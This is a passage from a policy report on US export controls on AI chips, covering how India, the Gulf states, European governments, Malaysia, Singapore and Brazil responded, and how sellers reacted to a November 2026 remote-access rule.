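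Bhandari and Raja Mohan both see membership as a reversal of India's treatment under the diffusion rule. Bhandari calls the US policy change a "volte-face", since the declaration refers to giving trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and has no licensing requirements attached "yet". Raja Mohan writes that Trump was "effectively upgrading India". The middle tier's caps never stopped a sale, so Raja Mohan overstates what happened in saying that the tier had capped India's GPU imports and obstructed its efforts to train large models. The upgrade was mainly political, and India's licensing position returned to what it had been in 2024.

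The India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, a second document from the same week, addresses chips more directly. The two governments said they would encourage investment in data centres and cooperate on access to high-end computing and processors, according to NDTV's *India, US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order*. NDTV presents the partnership as a choice of free enterprise over restrictive controls. Like the trade framework, it sets no quantities.

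India has not tied itself to one supplier in return. After a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, South Asian Herald (2026) quoted S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics ministry, as saying that India was not over-dependent on "any one geography or any one source of supply" for its technology. That is hard to reconcile with Bhandari's observation that India's AI computing runs on Nvidia and Google chips, so it is probably better understood as a goal. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and wants Washington to promise not to arbitrarily withdraw technology that other countries have adopted.

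### An unlisted country

On 15 November 2026 India signed the San Francisco Declaration, another Pax Silica text, with the United States and eight other countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says the signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task. The declaration does not grant automatic access to controlled technology, as Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out.

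The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on remote access the same day. India was not among the five countries that now need licences. The Indian government does not appear to have commented, and much of the Indian coverage dealt with why other countries were on the list and who in India might profit.

Patrika, citing the Economic Times, suggested that India was emerging as a trusted alternative to Southeast Asia and that Reliance and Adani could benefit. As evidence, it mentioned that India had signed the San Francisco Declaration. But Singapore signed the declaration on the same day and was still put on the list, so signing it cannot be what protected India. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) gave a more plausible reason for the selection, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, who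 said that the four Southeast Asian countries had served as transshipment networks.

India's gain may also be smaller than the headlines implied. Patrika expected large US technology companies to be among the users of the new Indian data centres, but Prokerala's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reported that companies with US headquarters are exempt from the five-country licence requirement. The requirement therefore gives Microsoft or Google no new reason to move from Johor to Gujarat, though it does give one to Malaysian, Japanese or European operators if they can find customers. Patrika warned that Indian demand was too weak to fill the planned capacity, and that Ambani and Adani would have to compete with the companies already supplying the IndiaAI Mission.

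Indian companies can meanwhile keep buying AI chips. A week after the announcement, India Blooms' *L&T makes big AI push! Vyoma.AI to deploy NVIDIA's powerful B300 GPUs* (2026) reported that Vyoma.AI, part of the engineering group L&T, had won a multi-year deal to install more of Nvidia's B300 chips in Chennai. Based on the total processing performance (TPP) that CSIS's figures imply for this generation, the diffusion rule would have required L&T to get a licence once it bought more than about 450 B300s in a year. L&T now needs no licence, as long as it does not rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

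That condition could become important. Business Standard expected the IndiaAI Mission's suppliers to offer capacity to foreign companies, and Rhodium Group, writing three weeks before the rule, thought Chinese AI developers would be keen to rent India's spare chips while US rules allowed it. The rule closed most of that gap. However, if 14 unconnected Indian operators each stayed just under the threshold at one site, they could together rent about 10,600 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies without a licence. Trade on that scale would be lawful, but it might persuade Washington to add India to the list.

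New Delhi may prevent this for its own reasons. Rhodium Group notes that India has already used national security powers against Chinese technology companies. Bhandari expects any Indian ban on Chinese participation in AI supply chains to resemble India's earlier treatment of Huawei in telecoms, which Bhandari does not see as a favour to Washington.

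## How did the Gulf states respond?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had to bargain for chips more than a year before India had any reason to. The October 2023 rule covered both countries because they were on a US list of countries of missile technology concern. The first limits came slightly earlier. In August 2023, Nvidia told investors that US officials required licences to sell some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers, including some in the Middle East.

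BIS presumed approval for both countries, but this evidently did little for buyers while officials delayed decisions. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials had slowed licences for large shipments to the region while they reviewed the security risks. Microsoft later described itself as "one of the few companies" to get licences for the UAE from the Biden administration. Outsiders cannot count the refusals because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

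### G42 and its Chinese partners

The UAE's main AI company is G42, based in Abu Dhabi. It is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 had bought equipment from Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance.

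In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A month later the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. In February 2024 G42's investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in April 2024. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. According to Microsoft, the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer and data protection, and to check who their customers are.

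The agreement gave the US government assurance beyond G42's own promises, because Microsoft had invested in the company and could lose its own export licences if G42 broke the terms. But Microsoft also benefits when BIS approves more chips for the UAE, so it is not a neutral inspector.

### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft has published better figures than anyone else in the Gulf. By November 2025 it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s, under licences from the Biden administration. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft measured computing power by TPP, as BIS does, its stock equalled about 6,800 H100s. An Indian company could have ordered that many at any time before 2025 without a US licence.

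In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s to the UAE. The shipments consist of GB300s, each equivalent to about 12 A100s by BIS's measure, so the licences cover roughly 5,000 chips. Press reports often missed this distinction; Fortune (2025), for example, carried an Associated Press report that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips". Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* described the licences as nearly tripling Microsoft's computing power in the country, but on Microsoft's own numbers they would nearly quadruple it, from the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to 81,900.

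Microsoft did not describe the "updated and stringent technology safeguards" that came with the licences. It said its spending in the UAE would reach $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including the G42 stake and more than $10 billion for data centres. Washington, by contrast, asked the UAE to invest in the United States.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, Hancock (2026) expects it to be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with US partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

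Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for US companies. The Straits Times reported that, in return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. BIS's July 2026 announcements mention a commitment to matching investments but no promise about China, so the public evidence for that promise is press reporting.

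G42 waited six months for its first large approval. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips. This could mean 35,000 in total, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported 35,000 each, and Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* reported a combined total of up to 70,000.

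The Commerce Department licensed each of two Gulf companies to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or the equivalent in other models. CSIS's figures imply a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000 for a GB300, which makes 35,000 of them equal to about 133,000 H100s. (Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two such processors. If the Commerce Department counted modules, the true figure is twice as high.) The diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had scrapped as too restrictive, would have let an approved company hold 100,000 H100-equivalents in one country at that date. The licenses let each Gulf company buy about a third more than that.

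The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", Pietsch reported, and BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about them on the day of the announcement. The Commerce Department did not publish the requirements.

### From licences to a list of approved buyers

In July 2026, BIS upgraded the UAE's status, exempted a list of approved buyers from licence requirements, and removed G42's ceiling of 35,000 chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) extends the approval to government agencies but not to state-owned corporations or contractors. BIS's separate rules on prohibited uses and users still apply. Other companies can ask to join the list and should get a decision within 30 days.

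BIS expected the whole change, which also covers military and satellite equipment, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. Such a small reduction from such a large policy change suggests that the UAE's access to chips had depended on a few big decisions.

G42 and its affiliate Core42 can apply to stay on the list even if they have not become US companies when their approvals expire in April 2027. BIS could approve a G42 that was still Emirati, so Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, slightly overstates the requirement by writing that G42 "must" become American within nine months. The notice does not define what would make G42 a US company. According to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American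 investors.

This condition concerns who owns the company, and no other third state in this account has faced one like it. BIS's earlier demands concerned what a foreign company did with its chips and whom it dealt with.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia started later and has got less. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, launched only in May 2025, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), which lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI as Humain's partners. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, and Aramco, the state oil company, has a 49 per cent stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

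During the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, Humain said on 19 November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department licensed the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about 6 per cent of the planned number. Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain during the visit.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced the firmest purchase plan since then, which is smaller still, at up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. That is about 27,000 GPUs, or 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that deployment of Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, would begin in the last quarter of 2026, and that of its successor, Vera Rubin, in 2027. At the same power per GPU, Musk's data centre alone would hold some 160,000 GPUs, far more than Humain's licence covers.

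An unnamed US customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the 27,000 GPUs are spread evenly across that capacity, about 16,000 will serve that customer. Much of Saudi Arabia's apparent computing power will therefore serve American demand.

Humain is also borrowing to build far more power capacity than the GPUs it is financing would use. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies reports that up to $293 million will pay for GPUs drawing about 25 megawatts, or some 8,000 GPUs at the ratio above. The other $373 million will pay for substations and power lines able to support 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. Nexithon reads this as a bet that power connections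 will become scarcer than chips. The split also suits Humain because it needs US permission to import GB300s but not to build power lines.

No public source gives a count of the Nvidia chips that have reached Humain, but some AMD hardware has arrived. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems with AMD's MI355X chip were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad. The MI355X is far above the control threshold, so its seller needed a licence. The "equivalent" wording of November 2025 may have covered the chip.

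### Promised, licensed and delivered

The table separates three figures that news reports often run together. Conversions to H100s use BIS's measure of computing power.

| Deal | Promised or planned | Licensed | Known deliveries | Conditions made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, Biden-era licences | No separate figure | At least 21,500 A100-equivalents | 21,500 A100-equivalents (about 6,800 H100s) | Cybersecurity and national security terms; assurance agreement with G42 |
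| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | Part of $15.2 billion in spending to 2029 | 60,400 A100-equivalents (about 19,000 H100s) | No figure | "Stringent" safeguards, not described |
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year, by press reports | Up to 35,000 GB300s (about 133,000 H100s); no ceiling from July 2026 to April 2027 | No figure | Security and reporting terms; UAE investment in US data centres; US ownership or a new application by April 2027 |
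| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s (about 133,000 H100s) | AMD systems in use, number unknown; no Nvidia figure | Security and reporting terms, not published |

The capacity of the UAE's new buildings roughly indicates how many chips may arrive soon. In December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data centre company had finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. At Humain's ratio of GPUs to megawatts, they could hold about 64,000 GPUs, nearly twice the number allowed by G42's November 2025 licence. So when the ceiling was lifted in July, G42 did not yet have room for more chips than the ceiling had allowed.

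### War in the Gulf

The US and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 improved the UAE's legal access to chips and made its data centres harder to protect. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In a video released in April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target and claimed to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

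Emirati officials have since reconsidered the campus. Four of Reuters' sources said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country, and some described plans for air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. They expected the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

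Investors do not seem to have left. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported a view from a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away", although people at such forums have reason to sound confident.

Meanwhile, the war helped the UAE in Washington. BIS justified the July upgrade partly by citing the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented chip access as a reward for that help. This is a plausible explanation for the timing, but the chip provisions also carried out the May 2025 agreement, which was made nine months before the war.

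### The dispute over the deals

Supporters argue that the deals tie the Gulf to American technology. The Commerce Department wrote that the November 2025 approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, called the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and saw the approvals as a precedent for how the United States could regulate AI exports to partners. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the July upgrade of the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026).

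G42's record gives this argument some support. The company gave up Huawei equipment and its stakes in Chinese companies while it was seeking US chips, and switching back would be expensive once its data centres ran on Nvidia hardware and American software. But US companies would also come to depend on the Gulf. A US cloud company with a gigawatt of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi would lobby hard against any future rule that cut off the site.

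Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argued that the administration had relaxed the controls on the UAE significantly and that it was unclear what the United States had received. BIS cited the UAE's military help, its investment in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion, and its reaffirmed promise of matching investments. The $1 trillion had already been invested, so it does not show what the UAE gave in return for chips, and BIS gave no amount or timetable for the matching investments. The critics are therefore right that nobody outside the two governments can check the bargain from the public record.

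The rule also promises to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify. The investment does not prove a favour in return, but it makes the lack of a published reason for the promise more troubling, since BIS named no other company in this way.

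Another objection concerns the location of the chips. The Biden administration had wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and a 5-gigawatt campus could hold about 1.6 million GPUs at Humain's ratio of chips to power. Supporters can reply that US companies will run much of the campus, but American ownership gives only limited protection against a change of policy in Abu Dhabi and none against missiles. The attacks of March 2026 made the security of distant data centres a practical concern.

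Mattone also reported a fear that Chinese companies could end up renting the UAE's computing power. The November 2026 rule has since closed much of this route, because its threshold for Chinese customers equals only about 200 GB300s, though smaller rentals remain possible.

The turmoil at Nvidia in November 2026 gave critics in Congress another chance to push for chip controls. Hancock reports that senior lawmakers of both parties called for including them in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts, with more attention to compliance and fewer "splashy announcements".

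### Evidence on compliance

There is more evidence that systems for ensuring compliance exist than that the rules are being followed. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and calls the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. Microsoft says it has built a system, based on standard auditing practice, to carry out its agreement with G42. The licences of November 2025 require reports to BIS. Neither BIS nor the companies have published those reports, an independent audit of G42's break with Huawei, or a count of chips on site.

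None of the large smuggling cases described earlier ran through the Gulf, which is mildly reassuring, but few advanced chips had reached the region when most of those cases took place. BIS describes the UAE as a logistics hub and acknowledges the need to stop "illicit procurement networks" from using it. A fairer test will come once the first 200 megawatts of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi are full, because inspectors will then have tens of thousands of chips to count.

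### Why India and the Gulf got different terms

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that the UAE's placement in its new country group is unusual because the UAE belongs to none of the four international export control bodies. India joined three of them and took two decades to reach the same group. The comparison suggests that the two countries had different things to offer the United States.

The Gulf states had state money to invest in the United States and in American AI companies. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. India, by contrast, is seeking foreign capital for its own data centres. The Gulf also had cheap electricity, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Semafor was an attraction of the UAE. Indian projects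 struggle with the grid and dozens of approvals.

The UAE could also act through a single company, G42. When Washington wanted a break with Chinese suppliers, Sheikh Tahnoun could speak for both G42 and the security establishment. India's AI hardware belongs to many private firms, and New Delhi could not have made such a commitment for them. The UAE could also bargain with its Chinese ties, which had caused much of the American suspicion, whereas India had no AI relationship with Huawei of comparable value to give up.

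During the war, the UAE also gave the US military help, which India was unlikely to offer against Iran. That help partly explains why the US treated the UAE and Saudi Arabia differently. Saudi Arabia also had money, energy and a state-owned AI company, Humain, yet it still needed licences in December 2026. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) described the UAE as the first Arab nation with A:5 status. BIS credited the UAE with its part in the strikes and with years of work on export controls, and has not published a similar justification for Saudi Arabia. The UAE's G42 had also begun cutting ties with China more than a year before Humain existed.

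India has a far larger domestic market and supply of engineers than the Gulf states, so US companies wanted to build there even without a special agreement between governments. Its membership of the export control bodies also gave it a general claim to trust that, unlike the Gulf's, did not depend on one company or one president. Washington also values India as a counterweight to China in Asia, a role that neither Gulf state can fill.

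Because of these strengths, India got easier terms but less attention. Indian buyers had no licence requirement to negotiate away, so New Delhi gave up little and received no written promise about chips. The UAE traded investment, its Chinese ties and perhaps part of G42's ownership for approvals that name the companies they cover. An Indian company can order 35,000 GB300s for its own use without any of the reporting conditions that Humain accepted, and G42 can do the same until April.

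## How did other limited states respond?

Few other governments had as much to offer Washington as the UAE did. The European Commission and Poland protested, Switzerland lobbied in private, and Malaysia introduced its own export control. The US changed its policy for many countries at once in May 2025 and again in November 2026, which makes it possible to compare what these approaches achieved.

### Protest and lobbying over the diffusion rule

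The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the diffusion rule. Two commissioners argued that Europe was a customer and not a threat, and complained that the limits covered only some member states. The Commission conducts trade policy for all 27, so it could speak for Estonia or Portugal, which have little influence in Washington on their own.

Poland had the largest economy of the 17 EU members outside the favoured group. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, publicly criticised the rule while Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which made it clearer what Poland stood to lose. Poland and the three Baltic states later bid together to host one. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an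 H100, the site would have needed twice Poland's three-year licensed allocation. An operator with validated status could have bought chips outside that allocation, but a French company could have equipped a site in France after little more than signing a certificate.

When the Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, its remark about "second-tier status" resembled the Commission's complaint. This does not show that the Commission persuaded the department, because Nvidia and Oracle had also attacked the rule, and the new administration had its own reasons to undo one of President Biden's last acts.

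The EU made its concessions in August 2025, when its members no longer faced quotas. In a joint statement with the United States, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips and planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones. Because the quotas had already ended, these promises were part of settling a tariff dispute, much like India's promise to buy GPUs.

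Swiss officials raised the matter with their US counterparts and avoided a public quarrel. Their national supercomputer, Alps in Lugano, opened in 2024 with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Those chips arrived too early to count against the country's quota, but an equally powerful replacement would have been about six times the small-order limit and used a fifth of the quota.

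Israel also said little in public, although it had lost more status. BIS had exempted it from the 2023 licence requirement but then put it in the middle tier. Nvidia's engineering centre in Israel is one of its largest outside the United States, and the rule's exception for hardware developers would have protected much of the work there. The exception would not have covered an Israeli cloud company that wanted to rent out chips.

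None of these governments won promotion to the favoured group, which still had 18 foreign members when BIS abandoned it. All of them then got the same relief on the same day, so Poland, which had protested, fared the same as Switzerland. The Swiss or the Israelis may have had some influence through private lobbying, which leaves few traces.

### Malaysia's permit

In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting US AI chips from the country would need a permit. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the requirement covers exports, re-exports, transshipments and transit of high-performance US chips.

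Malaysia's permit requirement is based on a catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods not on the country's control list. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The trade ministry said this would close a gap while it considered adding AI chips to the list.

The table shows what the permit would cover if a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor bought 800 H100s, and what US rules have required since November 2026.

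| What the operator does | Malaysian permit needed? | US licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Imports the 800 chips from Taiwan for its own use | No | Yes |
| Sells them to another Malaysian company | No | Yes |
| Ships them to a buyer in China | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps them and rents all 800 to a Chinese company | No | Yes |

Malaysia required a permit only when chips left the country. The permit system gave the authorities no record of who had imported chips or where they were, so an inspector could not easily notice that some were missing. Smugglers willing to break US law were also unlikely to apply for a Malaysian permit. The requirement did not restrict remote access, because rented chips stay in the country.

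Malaysia went further in October 2025, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia agreed to align itself with US export controls, including those that no international body had agreed, and to stop its companies from undermining them by supplying what US companies were barred from supplying. In return, the US fixed its tariff on most Malaysian exports at 19 per cent and exempted some goods. The list of November 2026 still included Malaysia.

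BIS has not explained why it judged the permit insufficient, but the Megaspeed case suggests a reason. In November BIS also added Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). One of them, Speedmatrix, had brought chips into Malaysia. Sixteen months after the permit began, the Malaysian trade ministry was still checking whether those chips had left the country lawfully, EconoTimes reported. Megaspeed made some of its imports before July 2025, when Malaysia did not yet require a permit, so chips could have gone to China in breach of US law without breaking the Malaysian rule.

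### Singapore's offer of inspections

Singapore has refused to do what Malaysia promised. It enforces its own laws and the controls that international bodies agree on, but not another country's unilateral controls. But it prosecutes companies that lie to suppliers or officials, and it lets US inspectors in.

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, and looked into whether Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. In June 2025 BIS officials visited Megaspeed to check its goods, documents and chip use, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The police eventually gave Huang a stern warning (a formal caution in place of prosecution) for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning.

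That is a modest result for a case involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. But Singapore had acted before the scandal at Nvidia became public, and the BIS visit took place in the same month that, according to the US, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong also disputes that Singapore uses a vast number of chips. Tham reports figures for 2025 showing that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but that only 1 per cent of the chips were for use there. Sellers ship most of the rest directly to other destinations, so they never enter Singapore. This gap explains why Singapore keeps appearing in discussions of smuggling, but it isn't evidence of smuggling in itself, because multinational companies often buy chips through a Singapore office for use elsewhere.

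### Answers to the November 2026 rule

Singapore's ministers responded to the rule without attacking it. On 17 November, two ministries said they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully" and talking to affected companies and US officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, had already said Singapore and the US would keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

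Teo also met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology. Wong offered to help US officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, and expected some loss of transshipment business. Singapore is in effect offering inspections in exchange for easier licences, while keeping its principle about foreign controls.

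Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the US rule on AI chips. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) quoted him as saying that the rule would give investors "clear direction", although his ministry still wanted Washington to clarify the licensing procedure and what operators could offer to third parties. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by its data centres' tenants. A day later, a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other agencies would help review past shipments, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

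By 1 December Malaysia's government had ordered the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or deal with the seven blacklisted companies. On the same day Johari asked Washington to name the companies that import Nvidia's chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the controls without knowing who the importers were, The News International reported.

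The complaint is fair, but Malaysia could collect some of the information itself by requiring importers to declare the chips when they arrive. BIS will soon hold much of the information, from licence applications and from the reports that exempt US companies must file, though confidentiality rules may limit what it can share.

Anwar's position is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presented his remarks of 1 December as a response to the new rule. But his remarks were about chips leaving Malaysia, not licences for chips entering Malaysian data centres. He said US companies could export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, and BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition. He may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks, or confusing such a demand with the rule.

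Anwar also said Malaysia would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The November rule sets no such condition, so he could comply with it and still sound defiant. But the 2025 trade agreement seems to rule out supplying from Malaysia what US companies may not supply, so his promise would be tested if Washington decided that a Chinese chip factory there was doing this.

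Indonesia and Thailand do not appear to have answered in comparable detail. BIS added at least one Megaspeed affiliate in Thailand to the Entity List, which gives some idea of why it was concerned about the country. Another affiliate, PT Megaspeed International, has the prefix of an Indonesian limited company, although The News International lists it as Malaysian.

### Why is Brazil on the list?

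On 17 November, Brazil's government was still assessing the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) describes Brazil's listing as preventive and notes that the rule neither names a Brazilian company nor gives evidence of diversion in Brazil.

The most concrete explanation is a data centre for ByteDance in the north-eastern state of Ceará, which Souza's *Data center no Brasil* cites to explain Washington's interest in who uses chips in Brazil. But BIS did not need a licence requirement for Brazil to control that site, because it already required a licence for chips bought by a Chinese-owned company anywhere, and the new limit on Chinese customers applies in every country. The listing adds a licence requirement for Brazilian, Japanese or German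 buyers with no Chinese customers.

US officials may have listed Brazil as a preventive measure. Brazil has plenty of renewable electricity and offers tax relief for data centres under a programme called Redata, so it could attract Chinese business that Malaysia loses. However, India also offers tax relief and is not on the list.

Politics is another possible reason. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and relations with President Lula's government were already poor. The Treasury and the White House wrote the November rule, which would have made it easier for political motives to affect the list, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Concern about future Chinese data centres seems the most likely reason, but it is not strong enough to explain why BIS treated Brazil more strictly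 than India.

The harm to Brazil is easier to identify. The science ministry plans to spend about 1 billion reais on a public supercomputer that may need thousands of AI chips. Queiroz notes that the rule makes no exception for public institutions, so the government could secure the money, choose a supplier and still have to wait for a US licence. Redata's tax relief may also help US companies more than intended. A Brazilian company that qualifies for it must apply to BIS for its chips, while a US competitor only has to file monthly reports on its equipment.

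### What sellers and operators did

Private companies began restricting Chinese customers before the US government did. In early November Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further and refused to supply "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, if any of the capacity would go to Chinese customers. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributed this to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people.

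BIS allows a data centre to rent up to about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, but sellers reportedly allow none. They have good reason to be cautious, because they cannot easily monitor a customer's tenants and could face penalties if rentals exceeded the limit. A commenter predicted this over-compliance in 2022, and it could spread to countries that BIS has not listed. An Indian operator that lawfully wanted to rent 500 chips to a Chinese company might find no one willing to sell it the hardware.

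Before allocating any chips, Nvidia now also asks neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is right, Nvidia may soon know more than the Malaysian trade ministry about who uses the chips in Malaysian data centres.

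Operators that had counted on Chinese tenants looked for other tenants. Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers had put thousands of B300s on the market, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian operators were seeking US customers. Stan reported that the rental price of a B300 had fallen by about 7 per cent in a month. Such a small drop suggests other demand for the chips, though most of that month came before the rule. Local companies that rent the chips may benefit from lower prices.

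Planned data centres seem to have suffered more than existing ones. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that by 13 November, bankers were saying about half of the financing deals for new projects in Malaysia had stalled. BIS had not yet announced anything, so lenders were reacting to the risk of a rule whose terms they could not know. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, so even a delay is expensive.

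### Did any of these responses work?

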